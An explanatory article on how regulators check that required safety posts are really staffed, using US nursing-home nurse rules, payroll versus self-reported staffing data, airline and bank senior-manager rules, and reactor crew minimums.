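# How regulators check that required safety posts are filled, and whether self-reported staffing surveys are enough

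## What it means for a required safety post to be filled

A mandated safety role is a post or duty that a law, licence or binding commitment requires an organisation to staff for the sake of safety, such as a nurse on duty, an infection-control lead or a data protection officer. To enforce such a requirement, a regulator has to find out whether someone is really filling the role, usually from a distance and often for thousands of sites at once. The same difficulty arises with companies that develop the most capable AI models, wherever a law or commitment requires them to keep safety staff, but regulators of older industries have dealt with it for decades.

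US nursing homes are a simple example of the problem. Any home that takes money from Medicare or Medicaid, the two large public health insurance programmes, must have a registered nurse at work for at least eight consecutive hours a day, seven days a week. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programmes, put the number of certified homes at 14,752 (CMS, 2025), and it has no staff in them on an ordinary Sunday. Its information about the nurse comes mainly from visits by state inspectors and from the Payroll-Based Journal, a federal system in which homes report each worker's paid hours for each day.

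*CMS Use of Staffing Data To Inform State Oversight of Nursing Homes*, a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that CMS uses those daily figures to alert state inspectors to homes with zero registered-nurse hours, and leaves out homes with more than zero but fewer than eight. A home that reports one hour has also broken the eight-hour rule, unless it holds a waiver. The inspector general recommended that CMS tell the states about every home that appears to fall short. CMS did not agree, and the recommendation is still open.

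### Five questions inside one

"Is the post filled?" sounds like a single question. A check may in fact answer any of five:

1. Does the post exist in the organisation?
2. Has the organisation appointed someone to it?
3. Is that person qualified?
4. Is the person present for the required hours?
5. Does the person do the work, with enough authority to do it properly?

An organisation chart, a letter of appointment and a licensing register are usually enough to establish that a post exists, that someone has been appointed to it and that the person is qualified. Those answers stay true for months. Presence is harder to check because it can change from one shift to the next. Deciding whether the person is actually doing the job takes judgement about what they did all day and whether anyone listened to them.

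A required post can have a nominal holder, someone who has the title but lacks the time, presence or authority to do the work. For example, every US nursing home must have a director of nursing unless it holds a waiver. The director must be a registered nurse and work full-time, which the federal inspectors' guidance, *Tag F727* (2022), defines as 40 or more hours a week. Suppose a home with 90 residents appoints a nurse with a valid licence, but she spends three days a week at another home in the same chain. On the other two days she fills in as charge nurse, the licensed nurse in charge of a shift, although the rules forbid this in homes with an average daily occupancy above 60. She also cannot change the rota without a regional manager's consent. If a regulator's form has boxes only for the director's name, date of appointment and licence number, the home can complete it truthfully, even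 though she is absent for most of the week and has little authority when she is there.

Sometimes the law requires a post without saying how many hours the person must work. The US Code of Federal Regulations (online edition, eCFR) requires a nursing home to designate a physician as medical director, responsible for carrying out resident care policies and coordinating medical care, but the paragraph sets no minimum hours. A regulator therefore can't check the medical director's hours against a minimum and must look at whether the policies exist and care is coordinated.

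### Three forms of mandate

Legislators write these requirements in three main ways, and the wording decides which of the five questions a check has to answer.

A named post is a particular officer that an organisation must have, such as the medical director of a nursing home. Outside healthcare, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires certain organisations to designate a data protection officer. Regulators can easily check that someone has been appointed, but checking anything beyond that is rather hard.

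A ratio sets the amount of staff in proportion to the people at risk, while a headcount sets it as a number of full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time people count as one. US aviation rules base the minimum number of flight attendants on an airliner on its number of passenger seats. In nursing homes the usual unit is hours per resident day, the nursing hours worked in a day divided by the number of residents. New York requires an average of 3.5, with at least 2.2 from certified nurse aides and 1.1 from licensed nurses, according to London Business News' *Trial Attorney David Oddo on the cost of nursing home neglect*. A home with 100 residents needs 350 hours a day on average: 220 from aides, 110 from licensed nurses and the other 20 from either.

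A home can be well staffed on weekdays and short-staffed on Sundays and still meet its required average for the quarter. CMS acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 repeal of federal ratios that a home that complied over a month or a quarter might still have had to move staff between days to comply every day.

A coverage rule requires someone to be on duty at stated times, not merely employed. The eight-hour nurse rule is one example. Another is the US nuclear rule that a person with a senior operator's licence must be in the control room whenever a reactor is operating. A coverage rule does not adjust for the size of the facility. Eight hours of a registered nurse's time comes to 12 minutes per resident in a home of 40 people and 2.4 minutes in a home of 200, but both homes comply.

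None of the three forms secures the fifth answer. A nurse can be in the building for eight hours and spend them on paperwork.

### Where evidence comes from and how a check goes wrong

A regulator can draw on five sources of evidence:

- The organisation's own return gives its account of its staffing, cheaply and for every site, but on its own word.
- The organisation's records, such as payroll, timesheets and licences, exist partly for other purposes and leave a trail that someone else can examine.
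- Inspectors' visits let the regulator see who is there, on the days when inspectors come.
- Independent audits put the records and the practice before a party other than the organisation and its ordinary inspectors.
- The organisation's staff know who turned up and who had a say, if they feel safe enough to tell.

Whichever source a regulator uses, it can mistakenly pass a post that nobody staffs or accuse an organisation that has staffed the post as the law requires.

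CMS's list of homes with zero nurse hours leaves out any home that reports even one hour. Listing every home that reports fewer than eight hours would catch more failures, but not all of them, because the rule requires eight consecutive hours and a daily total doesn't show when nurses worked. If two nurses both work from nine until one, the home reports eight paid hours but has had a nurse present for only four.

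The definition of a measure can hide a shortfall even when every reported figure is accurate. In *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026) examined the federal measure of staff turnover, which counts only workers who complete at least 120 hours in their first 90 days. They rebuilt the measure from payroll data, then recalculated it with all new hires included. By 2022–2023 the official definition left out 45 percent of nursing hires, so a home whose new staff kept leaving within weeks could look stable. When the researchers ranked homes in ten equal groups, only 30 percent stayed in the same group under both definitions. The study is good evidence that changing the definition changes how homes rank. It is weaker evidence that the official ranking misleads anyone about care, because the wider measure did not predict the quality of care any better.

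The opposite error, wrongly accusing a facility of a violation, often comes from a lawful exception that the data do not contain. Under federal rules, a state may waive the nurse requirements for a nursing facility that has tried hard to recruit, including by offering the going local wage, if the waiver will not endanger residents and a registered nurse or physician is required to respond immediately to the facility's phone calls. A separate federal waiver covers some rural skilled nursing facilities that have one full-time registered nurse for 40 hours a week. The ordinary rule requires eight hours a day, seven days a week, or 56 hours, so payroll data alone would make such a facility appear 16 hours short each week even though the waiver allows it.

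Whether a home complies depends as much on its paperwork as on its circumstances. According to slides from the Minnesota Department of Health (2026), a home can ask for a waiver at any time, but inspectors must visit before it gets one. A home with no nurse and no current waiver first receives a citation, and the state then decides whether it qualifies for a waiver. The citation is legally correct because the home had no permission to go without a nurse that day, but it doesn't prove neglect.

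Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, and when most organisations comply, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones even if the check looks accurate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 homes, 40 had no nurse on a given day. A check that detects nine in ten of the unstaffed homes will flag 36 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in twenty of the 960 staffed homes, that adds 48, so more than half of the 84 flagged homes were in fact staffed. The check also misses four unstaffed homes, whose residents bear the consequences. Such flags are useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but they are a poor basis for fines. In New York, where the penalty is $2,000 a day, a wrong finding covering 30 days would cost a home $60,000.

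### What US nursing homes must do now

The federal requirements in force in 2026 combine several named posts with two coverage rules and a general duty. In the eCFR text, a home must:

- have enough nursing staff, with the right skills, for the number of its residents and the severity of their conditions;
- provide licensed nurses and other nursing personnel around the clock, with a licensed nurse in charge of each shift;
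- use a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours every day;
- designate a registered nurse as full-time director of nursing.

The regulation also requires the home, in most cases, to get confirmation from a state registry that an aide has met the competency requirements before the aide starts work. At the start of each shift, the home must post, where visitors can see it, a notice giving the number of nurses and aides, their hours and the number of residents. It must keep those figures for at least 18 months.

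There is no federal staffing ratio, though one existed briefly on paper, and its fate explains why the eight-hour rule matters so much. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa recounted the history in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Congress required round-the-clock nursing and one full-time registered nurse in 1965, then added the daily eight-hour rule in 1987. Federal health officials declined to set ratios in 1974, 1980 and 2016, citing the differences between homes and, in 1980, a lack of conclusive evidence for any particular number. The Institute of Medicine also judged simple ratios inappropriate in a 1986 report, because residents' needs vary widely within the same home.

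Under the Biden administration, CMS's *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024) required a registered nurse on site 24 hours a day, seven days a week. It also required 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and at least 2.45 from aides. For a home with 100 residents, that meant 55 hours of registered nursing a day, compared with eight under the older rule. The agency staggered the start dates between May 2026 and May 2029.

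Courts struck down the standards before any of those dates arrived. In its *Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas vacated both the 24-hour requirement and the hourly minimums on 7 April 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *American Health Care Association v. Kennedy*, the court held that both requirements conflicted with the 1987 law, in which Congress had chosen eight hours a day and had told homes to staff according to residents' individual needs. The Iowa court struck down the same two requirements on 18 June. It left in place a stronger duty on homes to assess what staff their residents need, and a duty on states to report how much Medicaid money goes to care workers' pay.

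In a law of 4 July 2025, Congress then barred the agency from enforcing the minimums until 30 September 2034, as CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) explains. That repeal, published on 3 December 2025, removed the minimums from the regulations and restored the eight-hour requirement, effective 2 February 2026.

Span's *These 3 policy moves are likely to change health care* quotes both sides of the debate over the ratio. A residents' advocate cited a University of Pennsylvania estimate that it would save 13,000 lives a year, and an industry executive said it demanded 100,000 additional caregivers who do not exist. CMS estimated that repeal would save about $55 billion over ten years and add about $3.3 billion in Medicare costs. The savings figure needs some care because it includes years in which Congress had already forbidden enforcement.

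States can still go further, and Span counted 35 states, plus the District of Columbia, with their own staffing standards. New York's law took effect in April 2022, but London Business News reported that the state issued its first fines only in 2026. It fined 45 homes a total of more than $8 million, though roughly half of the state's about 600 homes had missed the standard.

Federal requirements may change again. CMS has proposed dropping the Medicaid pay reporting that survived the Iowa case, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026). By contrast, Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee want to renew the staffing standards and have requested comments on doing so, according to Skilled Nursing News' *'Real Common Ground'* (2026). For now, federal inspectors can check the eight hours, the round-the-clock licensed nurse, the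 named posts, and the duty to have "sufficient" staff, which has no numerical minimum.

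## Writing the requirement so that it can be checked

To enforce a duty to have "sufficient" nurses, an inspector has to judge what each home's residents need. Even with a numerical minimum, two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same rota unless the rule also specifies who counts, which hours count, over what period, and what happens when somebody leaves.

### Who counts, and for which hours

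The Payroll-Based Journal covers contracted staff as well as employees, according to *Daily Variation in Nursing Home Staffing and Its Association With Quality Measures* by Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2022). Counting both makes sense for a rule that requires staff to be present, because an agency nurse can respond to a fall as well as an employee can. If a post is responsible for a whole programme, such as infection control, a regulator may want the same person there every week, and the rule then has to require this explicitly.

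Even an eight-hour requirement has to specify whether meal breaks count. CMS tells homes to deduct a half-hour meal break from each eight-hour shift, so a nurse who is in the building for eight hours is recorded in the journal as working 7.5. HHS OIG's *Some Nursing Homes' Reported Staffing Levels in 2018 Raise Concerns* (2020) therefore counted 7.5 hours as meeting the eight-hour rule and 22.5 hours as meeting the round-the-clock rule. Under a literal eight-hour threshold, every home with exactly one registered nurse on an ordinary shift would have failed.

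The journal also omits unpaid time. If a salaried nurse stays late to cover a gap, the extra hours don't appear, and the home seems to have had less staff than it did. The journal can also overstate cover because it doesn't record clock times. Three licensed nurses on the same day shift add up to 22.5 hours, which passes as round-the-clock cover. Because of these limitations, the inspector general made no finding on whether any home had complied.

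A rule should also say whether one person can fill two posts at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has different rules for different jobs. Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, someone with a senior operator's licence must directly supervise any alteration of a reactor's core, and the plant may not give that person other duties during the work. One reactor's licence, published by the NRC, requires a fire brigade of at least five, not counting the three crew members needed to shut the reactor down safely.

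In a 1986 letter, the NRC encouraged plants to combine a senior operator's post with that of the shift technical advisor, who gives the crew engineering advice. Its *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing* records that later events raised doubts about whether a minimum crew on an evening or night shift could perform every necessary function. One person can do both jobs on a quiet night, but the crew is a person short in an emergency, when it needs both done at once.

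### Four people sharing one job

Suppose a regulation requires each nursing home to have "at least one full-time equivalent infection-control officer" and defines full-time as 40 hours a week. In a hypothetical home, four nurses share infection control with their other duties:

| Nurse | Contract, hours a week | Hours set aside for infection control | Hours actually spent on it | Days on which the nurse does it |
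|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 6 | Monday, Tuesday |
| B | 40 | 12 | 5 | Tuesday, Wednesday |
| C | 30 | 10 | 4 | Wednesday |
| D | 20 | 6 | 3 | Monday |
| Total | 130 | 40 | 18 | 3 days out of 7 |

By headcount, the home has four officers and needs one. The nurses' full contracts add up to 130 hours, or 3.25 FTE. The contracts set aside 40 of those hours for infection control, which is exactly 1.0 FTE, so the home still complies by this measure. But other work took up most of the 40 hours, and the nurses spent only 18 hours on infection control, which is 0.45 FTE, less than half of the minimum.

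If the rule also required cover every day, the home would break it on four days a week, because nobody does infection-control work from Thursday to Sunday. If "cover" meant only that one of the four was in the building, the home could pass again, because nurse D works at weekends. The home could report all of these counts truthfully.

A second home employs one nurse who works only on infection control, 40 hours a week from Monday to Friday. She does more than twice as much infection control as the four nurses at the first home combined. Her home would still fail a rule requiring two designated officers, while the first home would pass.

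Contracted hours are cheap to verify, since an auditor needs only the contracts, but they show what the home planned. Hours actually spent are closer to what the regulator cares about. Someone has to log them, though, and it is usually staff whose employer benefits from a high figure. A checkable version of the rule might read:

- Each week, certified nurses, whether employees or contractors, must provide at least 40 hours of infection-control work.
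- An hour counts only if the nurse has no other duties during it.
- At least one of these nurses must do at least two such hours every day.
- The home must log each nurse's start and finish times and keep the log for 18 months.

The home with four nurses fails this version on total hours and on four days of the week. The home with one dedicated nurse also fails, at weekends. Whether weekend cover is worth the money is a policy question, so the regulator should decide it when writing the rule rather than leave it to an inspector during a visit.

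### How averages hide empty days

The federal minimums apply to each day separately, so a nursing home with a good quarterly average still violates them if a required post is empty on a single Sunday. The inspector general's review of 2018 data showed how often homes' own figures fell below the minimums.

Of 12,862 homes, 943 (7 percent) reported at least 30 days in the year below one or both of the federal minimums for registered and licensed nurses. Another 900 reported 16 to 29 such days, 5,127 reported one to 15, and about 46 percent reported none. The 943 homes averaged 58 days in the year with less than eight hours of registered nurse time. Weekends make up less than a third of the year, but 65 percent of the days below a minimum fell on them.

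Only two of the 12,862 homes had a waiver from the registered-nurse rule, and eight had one from the round-the-clock rule. Unpaid hours may account for some of the short days, but the inspector general did not compare the reports with payroll records, so homes may have overstated their staffing.

The public star ratings, which CMS bases on quarterly averages, hid much of this variation. To get five stars for registered nurse staffing in late 2018, a home had to average at least 63 minutes of registered nurse time per resident per day, adjusted for how ill its residents were. Homes with that rating reached the five-star level on 76 percent of days. The least consistent fifth of them missed it on 42 percent of days and sometimes dropped to the one-star level, below 19 minutes.

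In April 2018, CMS announced that it would cut a nursing home's staffing rating to one star if the home reported seven or more days in a quarter without any registered-nurse hours. A home could avoid this penalty and still fall short of the required eight hours a day. HHS OIG found that by the end of the year, 27 percent fewer homes reported that many days without a registered nurse, while 7 percent more reported days with some registered-nurse hours but fewer than eight. The second group was much larger to begin with, so the rise may involve about as many homes as the fall. The inspector general considered the trend an improvement overall.

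Mukamel and colleagues tried to measure the unevenness directly. Using data from 2017 and 2018, they counted the days when a home's staffing per resident was more than 20 percent below its own average for the year. The typical home had 116 such days a year for registered nurses and 22 for aides. They then ranked homes by average staffing and by number of low days. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.51 for registered nurses and 0.25 for aides, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none.

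The figure of 116 days sounds worse than it is, because a single nurse's sick day can make a day count as low even when the home remains far above the eight-hour minimum. A home with the study's averages of 90 residents and 0.41 registered-nurse hours per resident has about 37 of those hours a day, and one absent nurse removes roughly a fifth of them. In a small home, one absence removes a larger share.

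The measure also misses homes that are equally short of staff every day, because it compares each day's staffing with the home's own average. The measure can therefore supplement a fixed minimum but can't replace one.

In *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* (2024), Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues simulated adding a similar measure to the federal ratings. With a modest weight, the measure changed the staffing rating of 21 percent of 13,641 homes, none by more than one star. Doubling the weight changed the rating of 41 percent. Under the modest weight, 16 percent of homes with fewer than 50 beds lost a star and 5 percent gained one.

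A rule that uses an averaging period should say when the period starts. US reactor licences have limited staff to 72 hours of work in seven days, which means any seven consecutive days, according to a 1992 NRC memo. If the limit applied to calendar weeks, someone could work 12-hour shifts from Tuesday to Sunday and then from Monday to Saturday, 12 days in a row, without exceeding 72 hours in either week.

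### Rules built on named people

For senior posts, regulators often require an organization to name who holds each post instead of setting a minimum number of staff. eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* lists the full-time managers a US airline must have: a director of safety, a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief inspector, and a chief pilot for each category of aircraft it uses. The airline must list their names, business addresses, duties, and authority in its manual.

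The regulation lets an airline use "equivalent positions", and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may approve fewer or different posts if the airline shows that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety. An inspector who finds no director of safety must therefore check the airline's operations specifications for the titles that apply to it before alleging a violation. The regulation also does not define "full-time", although the federal guidance for nursing homes does.

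Qualifications are easier to check when the rule refers to something an outsider can look up. People can easily disagree about whether a manager meets the regulation's general requirement to be qualified through "training, experience, and expertise". A companion section is much more specific. It requires a director of operations to hold an airline transport pilot certificate and have at least three years' relevant managerial experience within the past six, according to a summary by the Allied Pilots Association, a pilots' union. The FAA uses résumés and references to validate the minimum experience of candidates for the required posts, according to its *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*.

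When one of these managers leaves, the airline has 10 days to notify the FAA of the change or vacancy. Under older FAA guidance, the notice should identify the vacant post and explain how the airline is filling it, for example by appointing a qualified employee. The regulation sets no separate deadline for filling the vacancy. A similar rule for other operators of large aeroplanes, also in the eCFR, excludes weekends and federal holidays from its 10 days, which extends the notice period to at least two weeks.

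Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced in 2016 after the financial crisis, goes further. Banks and insurers need a regulator's approval for each senior manager, so when a post falls vacant they must either leave it empty or use an unapproved stand-in. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises their financial soundness, described the compromise in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). Someone without approval could fill a temporary or reasonably unforeseen vacancy for up to 12 weeks in any 12 months. The firm had to find a candidate, apply and obtain a decision within that time.

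Since the rule changed on 24 April 2026, a firm has had 12 weeks to submit a complete application, and the regulators then have up to three months to decide. As the law firm Burges Salmon explains, the temporary cover can continue in the meantime. An unapproved person can therefore lawfully do the job for nearly six months. The period should usually be shorter, because the PRA had cut its median decision time from 62 days to 28 by last winter. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes shortening the statutory deadline.

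Some firms wanted 24 to 26 weeks just to apply. The PRA refused because it expects firms to plan for succession and feared that long periods of temporary cover would become normal. It now also requires stand-ins to follow the conduct rules for senior managers, and firms to report any breaches.

A time limit like this has to apply to the vacancy rather than to each person filling it. Otherwise a firm could appoint a new stand-in every 12 weeks and never seek approval. In Burges Salmon's example, the first stand-in leaves after 10 weeks, so a successor can serve for only two more weeks without approval.

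The regulator also needs to know when a time limit has started. According to *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026), before the 2026 changes firms did not have to tell the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how they treat customers and act in markets, that they were relying on the 12-week rule. The FCA could therefore have an approved name on file while someone else did the job.

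### Minimum crews at reactors

An airline can manage for a day without its director of safety, but an operating reactor needs licensed people in the control room at all times. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required an operator at the controls, but the senior operator could be elsewhere on the site or on call. In 1983 it published a rule setting a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators for each shift, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). The rule also defines an operating reactor as one in any mode except cold shutdown or refuelling, so plant staff and inspectors can agree on when the full requirement applies.

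Illness can still leave a shift one person short. Some reactor licences allow this for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, provided the plant acts immediately to restore the crew. One licence published by the NRC states this in a note to its table of minimum crews. It is reasonable for this limit to be much shorter than the 12 weeks allowed for banks, because a control room may need its full crew within minutes, while a bank can run for some time under a competent deputy.

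A regulator can calculate whether a plant has enough staff to provide the cover it claims. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one position filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or training. NRC reviewers consider, among other criteria, whether a plant has enough licensed staff for five shift rotations. By the same calculation, covering the eight hours a day required by the nursing-home rule takes 1.4 full-time nurses, so a home that employs only one cannot comply without overtime or outside help.

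Under eCFR's *Licenses*, the NRC also requires operators to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licences active. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before they can resume. The 56-hour minimum is low, but it prevents a plant from counting a nominal holder, such as a manager who passed the examination years ago and has rarely been in the control room since.

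The NRC based its fixed crew numbers on large light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, so they could require too many or too few people for a new design. Part 53, a licensing framework issued in 2026, instead lets applicants propose their own minimum crew and justify it with analysis. The framework is optional and leaves the older licensing routes in place, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

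NRC staff have already accepted a plan without a dedicated shift technical advisor, for a reactor designed by NuScale, after reviewing a control-room test, an analysis of operators' tasks and features of the design. Inspectors can still check a crew against the minimum the NRC has approved for that plant. The agency's harder task is deciding beforehand whether that minimum is high enough, and its reviewers have to rely partly on analysis from an applicant that would save money with a smaller crew. Whatever minimum the NRC approves, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* still requires whoever supervises a core alteration to be present and have no other duties.

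### What a register of names proves

An entry in a register, like a letter of appointment, shows that someone holds the post. If the regulator vets candidates, the entry is also evidence that the person was qualified when vetted. Inspectors can use the register to ask for the person by name and to find cases where two companies claim the same person as a full-time manager.

The person listed may still hold the post only in name. An airline's manual must state the authority of its director of safety, but she may lose every argument with the director of operations. An individual's nuclear licence is better evidence that the holder does the work, because it becomes inactive if they have not worked recent shifts. To check this, though, the regulator needs shift records as well as a list of names.

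A register can also be out of date even when everyone follows the rules. Reactor owners have 30 days to report that a licensed operator has left, according to CustomsMobile's *Notification of change in operator or senior operator status*. British financial firms do their own vetting of many staff below the senior managers and enter them in an FCA directory. The deadline for updating the directory has gone from seven business days to 20, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on reforms to the SMCR*. The FCA kept the seven-day limit for departures, according to a summary of its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). This distinction is sensible because showing an outdated job title does less harm than listing someone who has left.

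All these deadlines depend on the organisation reporting its own vacancies. If an airline's director of safety resigns and the airline doesn't report it, her name stays in the manual, and the FAA may not find out until someone tries to speak to her.

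## Running a self-reported survey and measuring its error

The FAA usually depends on an airline to report that its director of safety has left. Regulators often rely on a whole industry in the same way when they use a self-reported staffing survey, in which each organisation states its own staffing without attaching records to prove it. A survey costs little and can reach every site, but the regulator can't tell how accurate the answers are without comparing them with better evidence. US nursing homes offer a good comparison because CMS switched from rating them on a survey to rating them on payroll data in 2018.

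### The form nursing homes filled in

Until April 2018, CMS took the figures for its public staffing ratings from form CMS-671, the *Long Term Care Facility Application for Medicare and Medicaid*. The leader of the inspection team gave the form to the nursing home's administrator at each annual inspection, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services. Inspections came every nine to 15 months (Bowblis, 2022, *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation*), so CMS updated a home's figures about once a year.

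The staffing page had 39 numbered lines for different services and kinds of staff, from the director of nursing to housekeepers. On most lines, the home entered the hours worked by full-time, part-time and contract staff in its last complete pay period before the inspection. If the pay period was longer than two weeks, the home used the last 14 days. The answers therefore covered at most about 4 percent of the year.

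CMS's instructions dealt with many of the ambiguities that make staffing figures hard to compare. Homes had to:

- leave out paid leave and meal breaks of half an hour or more;
- include agency staff and other contractors;
- divide a worker's hours between jobs if he or she did more than one;
- treat anyone working 35 or more hours a week as full-time.

A clear definition can still differ from the one a particular rule uses. A director of nursing who worked 36 hours a week would count as full-time on the form but fall short of the 40 hours in CMS's guidance to inspectors.

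The form also couldn't show whether a home had met the daily eight-hour nurse rule, because it combined all the days into one total. Suppose a home had two registered nurses on duty every weekday and none at weekends. With 7.5 hours counted for each shift, it would report 150 registered-nurse hours for the fortnight. A home with one registered nurse on duty every day would report 105. The first home would look better staffed, although it had no registered nurse on four of the 14 days.

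The form was more informative than payroll data about waivers from the nurse requirements. Homes had to give the date of any waiver and the number of hours waived, so a reader could tell a lawful exception from a shortfall.

Whoever completed the form signed and dated it. CMS did not require the owner's or administrator's signature, and it printed no warning on the form about the penalty for a false answer. Homes did not have to attach timesheets, although Missouri told them to consult timesheets or electronic time records when filling in the hours. Missouri also told homes that CMS would soon require the state to check a sample of their staffing figures.

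Nursing homes had a reason to report high staffing figures. LeadingAge New York's *LeadingAge NY, LeadingAge Address Concerns About Nursing Home Staffing Data*, a notice from an association of nursing homes, says that insurers and other healthcare providers were using the star ratings to decide which homes to work with. A home could therefore lose business if it lost a star, and overstating its hours carried little risk unless someone checked.

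### What happened when payroll data replaced the form

Homes began filing payroll data in July 2016. According to CMS's *Payroll Based Journal Updates* (2018), an auditor can trace the reported hours back to payroll and other verifiable sources. CMS began using the payroll data for its public ratings in April 2018, as it had announced in *Transition to Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Staffing Measures on the Nursing Home Compare* (2018). By June it had removed the staffing page from the form (revised version, CMS 2018).

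Kaiser Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’*, published in July 2018, compared payroll data from more than 14,000 nursing homes with the homes' own earlier reports. Seven in ten had lower staffing in the payroll data. The average decrease was 12 percent, but the article doesn't make clear whether that average covers all the homes or only those whose figures fell. Seegert reports in *Data can help reporters investigate staffing levels in area nursing homes* that the Kaiser reporter checked his approach and conclusions with academic researchers and someone from the main industry trade group.

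A year later, Geng, Grabowski and Stevenson made a similar comparison in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (*Health Affairs*, 2019), using payroll records from 15,399 homes for April 2017 to March 2018. About 70 percent of the homes had reported more direct-care staffing under the old system than their payroll data showed, according to *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* in McKnight's. The discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes, smaller at non-profit homes and smallest at government-run ones.

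A 12 percent difference is large enough to matter to residents. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) uses payroll data from 2017 and 2018 to put average staffing at 3.85 hours per resident per day. If that is 12 percent below the self-reported level, homes had reported about 4.4 hours. In a home with 100 residents, the difference is about 52 staff hours a day, or seven shifts.

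Some homes had reported accurately. Kaiser Health News visited Beechtree, a home with 120 residents in Ithaca, New York, whose payroll records showed staffing similar to its earlier reports. But its four-star staffing rating did not show how much staffing varied, from one aide for every eight residents on its best-staffed days to one for every 18 on its worst.

### How much different counting rules can explain

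CMS discouraged people from comparing the two sets of figures. It said they shouldn't expect an exact match because the methods covered different periods and had different criteria for recording nurses' hours. David Gifford of the American Health Care Association, a trade group for nursing homes, likened the comparison to one between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Grabowski thought the comparison was worthwhile, and other researchers pointed out that CMS was using the new data for the same purpose as the old.

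Industry groups also complained, according to McKnight's, that payroll reporting deducts half an hour for meals and can omit the hours salaried staff work beyond 40 a week.

The argument about meal breaks is weak because CMS had already told homes to exclude them from the old form. Homes that followed the instructions would have reported 7.5 hours for an eight-hour shift under both systems. If every home had ignored the instructions and reported eight hours, the switch would have lowered reported hours by 6.25 percent, about half of the 12 percent gap. But that half would be due to errors in the survey answers rather than a difference between the two systems' rules.

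Self-reported forms and payroll data can show different hours for salaried staff. In *Which Employees Must be Reported on the CMS Long Term Care Facility*, Missouri's health department told homes to list 90 hours on the form for a director of nursing who had worked 90 hours in two weeks. Payroll data might list 80 for her.

Few workers are in her position, however. Geng and colleagues pointed out that four in five nursing-home employees are paid by the hour. If the other fifth each worked 45 hours a week and the payroll data showed 40, the data would understate total hours by only 2.4 percent. Those employees would have to work about 67 hours a week to produce a 12 percent gap on their own. Salaried hours may matter more in the figures for registered nurses, if they are more likely than aides to be on a salary.

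If every home had misreported meal breaks and every salaried employee worked 45 hours, payroll figures would be about 8.5 percent lower. Even these generous assumptions leave more than a quarter of the 12 percent gap unexplained. If homes followed the form's instructions, the two complaints explain only two or three percentage points of it. The conclusion is less secure if the 12 percent describes only the homes whose staffing fell, because the average gap across all homes would then be smaller.

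CMS also changed how it counts residents. It used to take the number from a second form that homes completed at the inspection, but for payroll-based ratings it calculates the number from residents' assessments. This change could have raised or lowered staffing per resident even if nobody's hours changed. Geng and colleagues also acknowledged that payroll data might not distinguish hours worked from paid time off. Counting paid time off as work would raise the payroll figures, so correcting that error would widen the gap.

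The discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes. Counting rules alone don't easily explain this, because each system gave every home the same instructions. For-profit homes may have had more salaried staff, brought in more people before inspections or overstated their hours more often, but the comparison can't show which.

### Misunderstanding, timing, missing answers and intent

A regulator needs to know why survey answers are wrong because each cause has a different remedy. For example, rewriting the instructions will help a confused administrator but won't deter a dishonest one.

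CMS (2003) told state inspection agencies in a memo that some nursing homes had misunderstood which staff to report. Some homes occupy only part of a building, and only that part is certified for Medicare or Medicaid. These homes should have reported staff for the certified beds alone, but some reported staff for the whole building. Suppose a home has 60 residents in certified beds who receive a total of 210 hours of care a day, and people elsewhere in the building receive another 120 hours. The correct figure is 3.5 hours per resident, but dividing all 330 hours by the 60 certified residents gives 5.5.

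CMS noticed the problem when it began comparing the staffing form with the separate form on residents. It added a line to the instructions and told inspectors to explain the rule to homes. According to the memo, the mistake was unfair to homes that had answered correctly, because their staffing looked low in comparison. Honest mistakes don't necessarily cancel out across an industry, because respondents who misread an instruction in the same way err in the same direction.

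Poor records can also produce wrong answers. Bowers, a researcher who has studied nursing homes, told WPR in *Nursing home staffing varies greatly* that false self-reports were sometimes deliberate, but that many homes didn't keep track of their staffing. A home with incomplete timesheets would have to start keeping proper ones, because clearer survey instructions would not help it.

Timing can make a truthful answer misleading. The reporting period on form CMS-671 ended before the inspectors arrived, so a home surprised by the visit couldn't add staff to that period. But homes could sometimes predict an inspection and bring in more staff beforehand. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Grabowski attributed the lower staffing levels in payroll data partly to this temporary increase and partly to the switch away from self-reporting.

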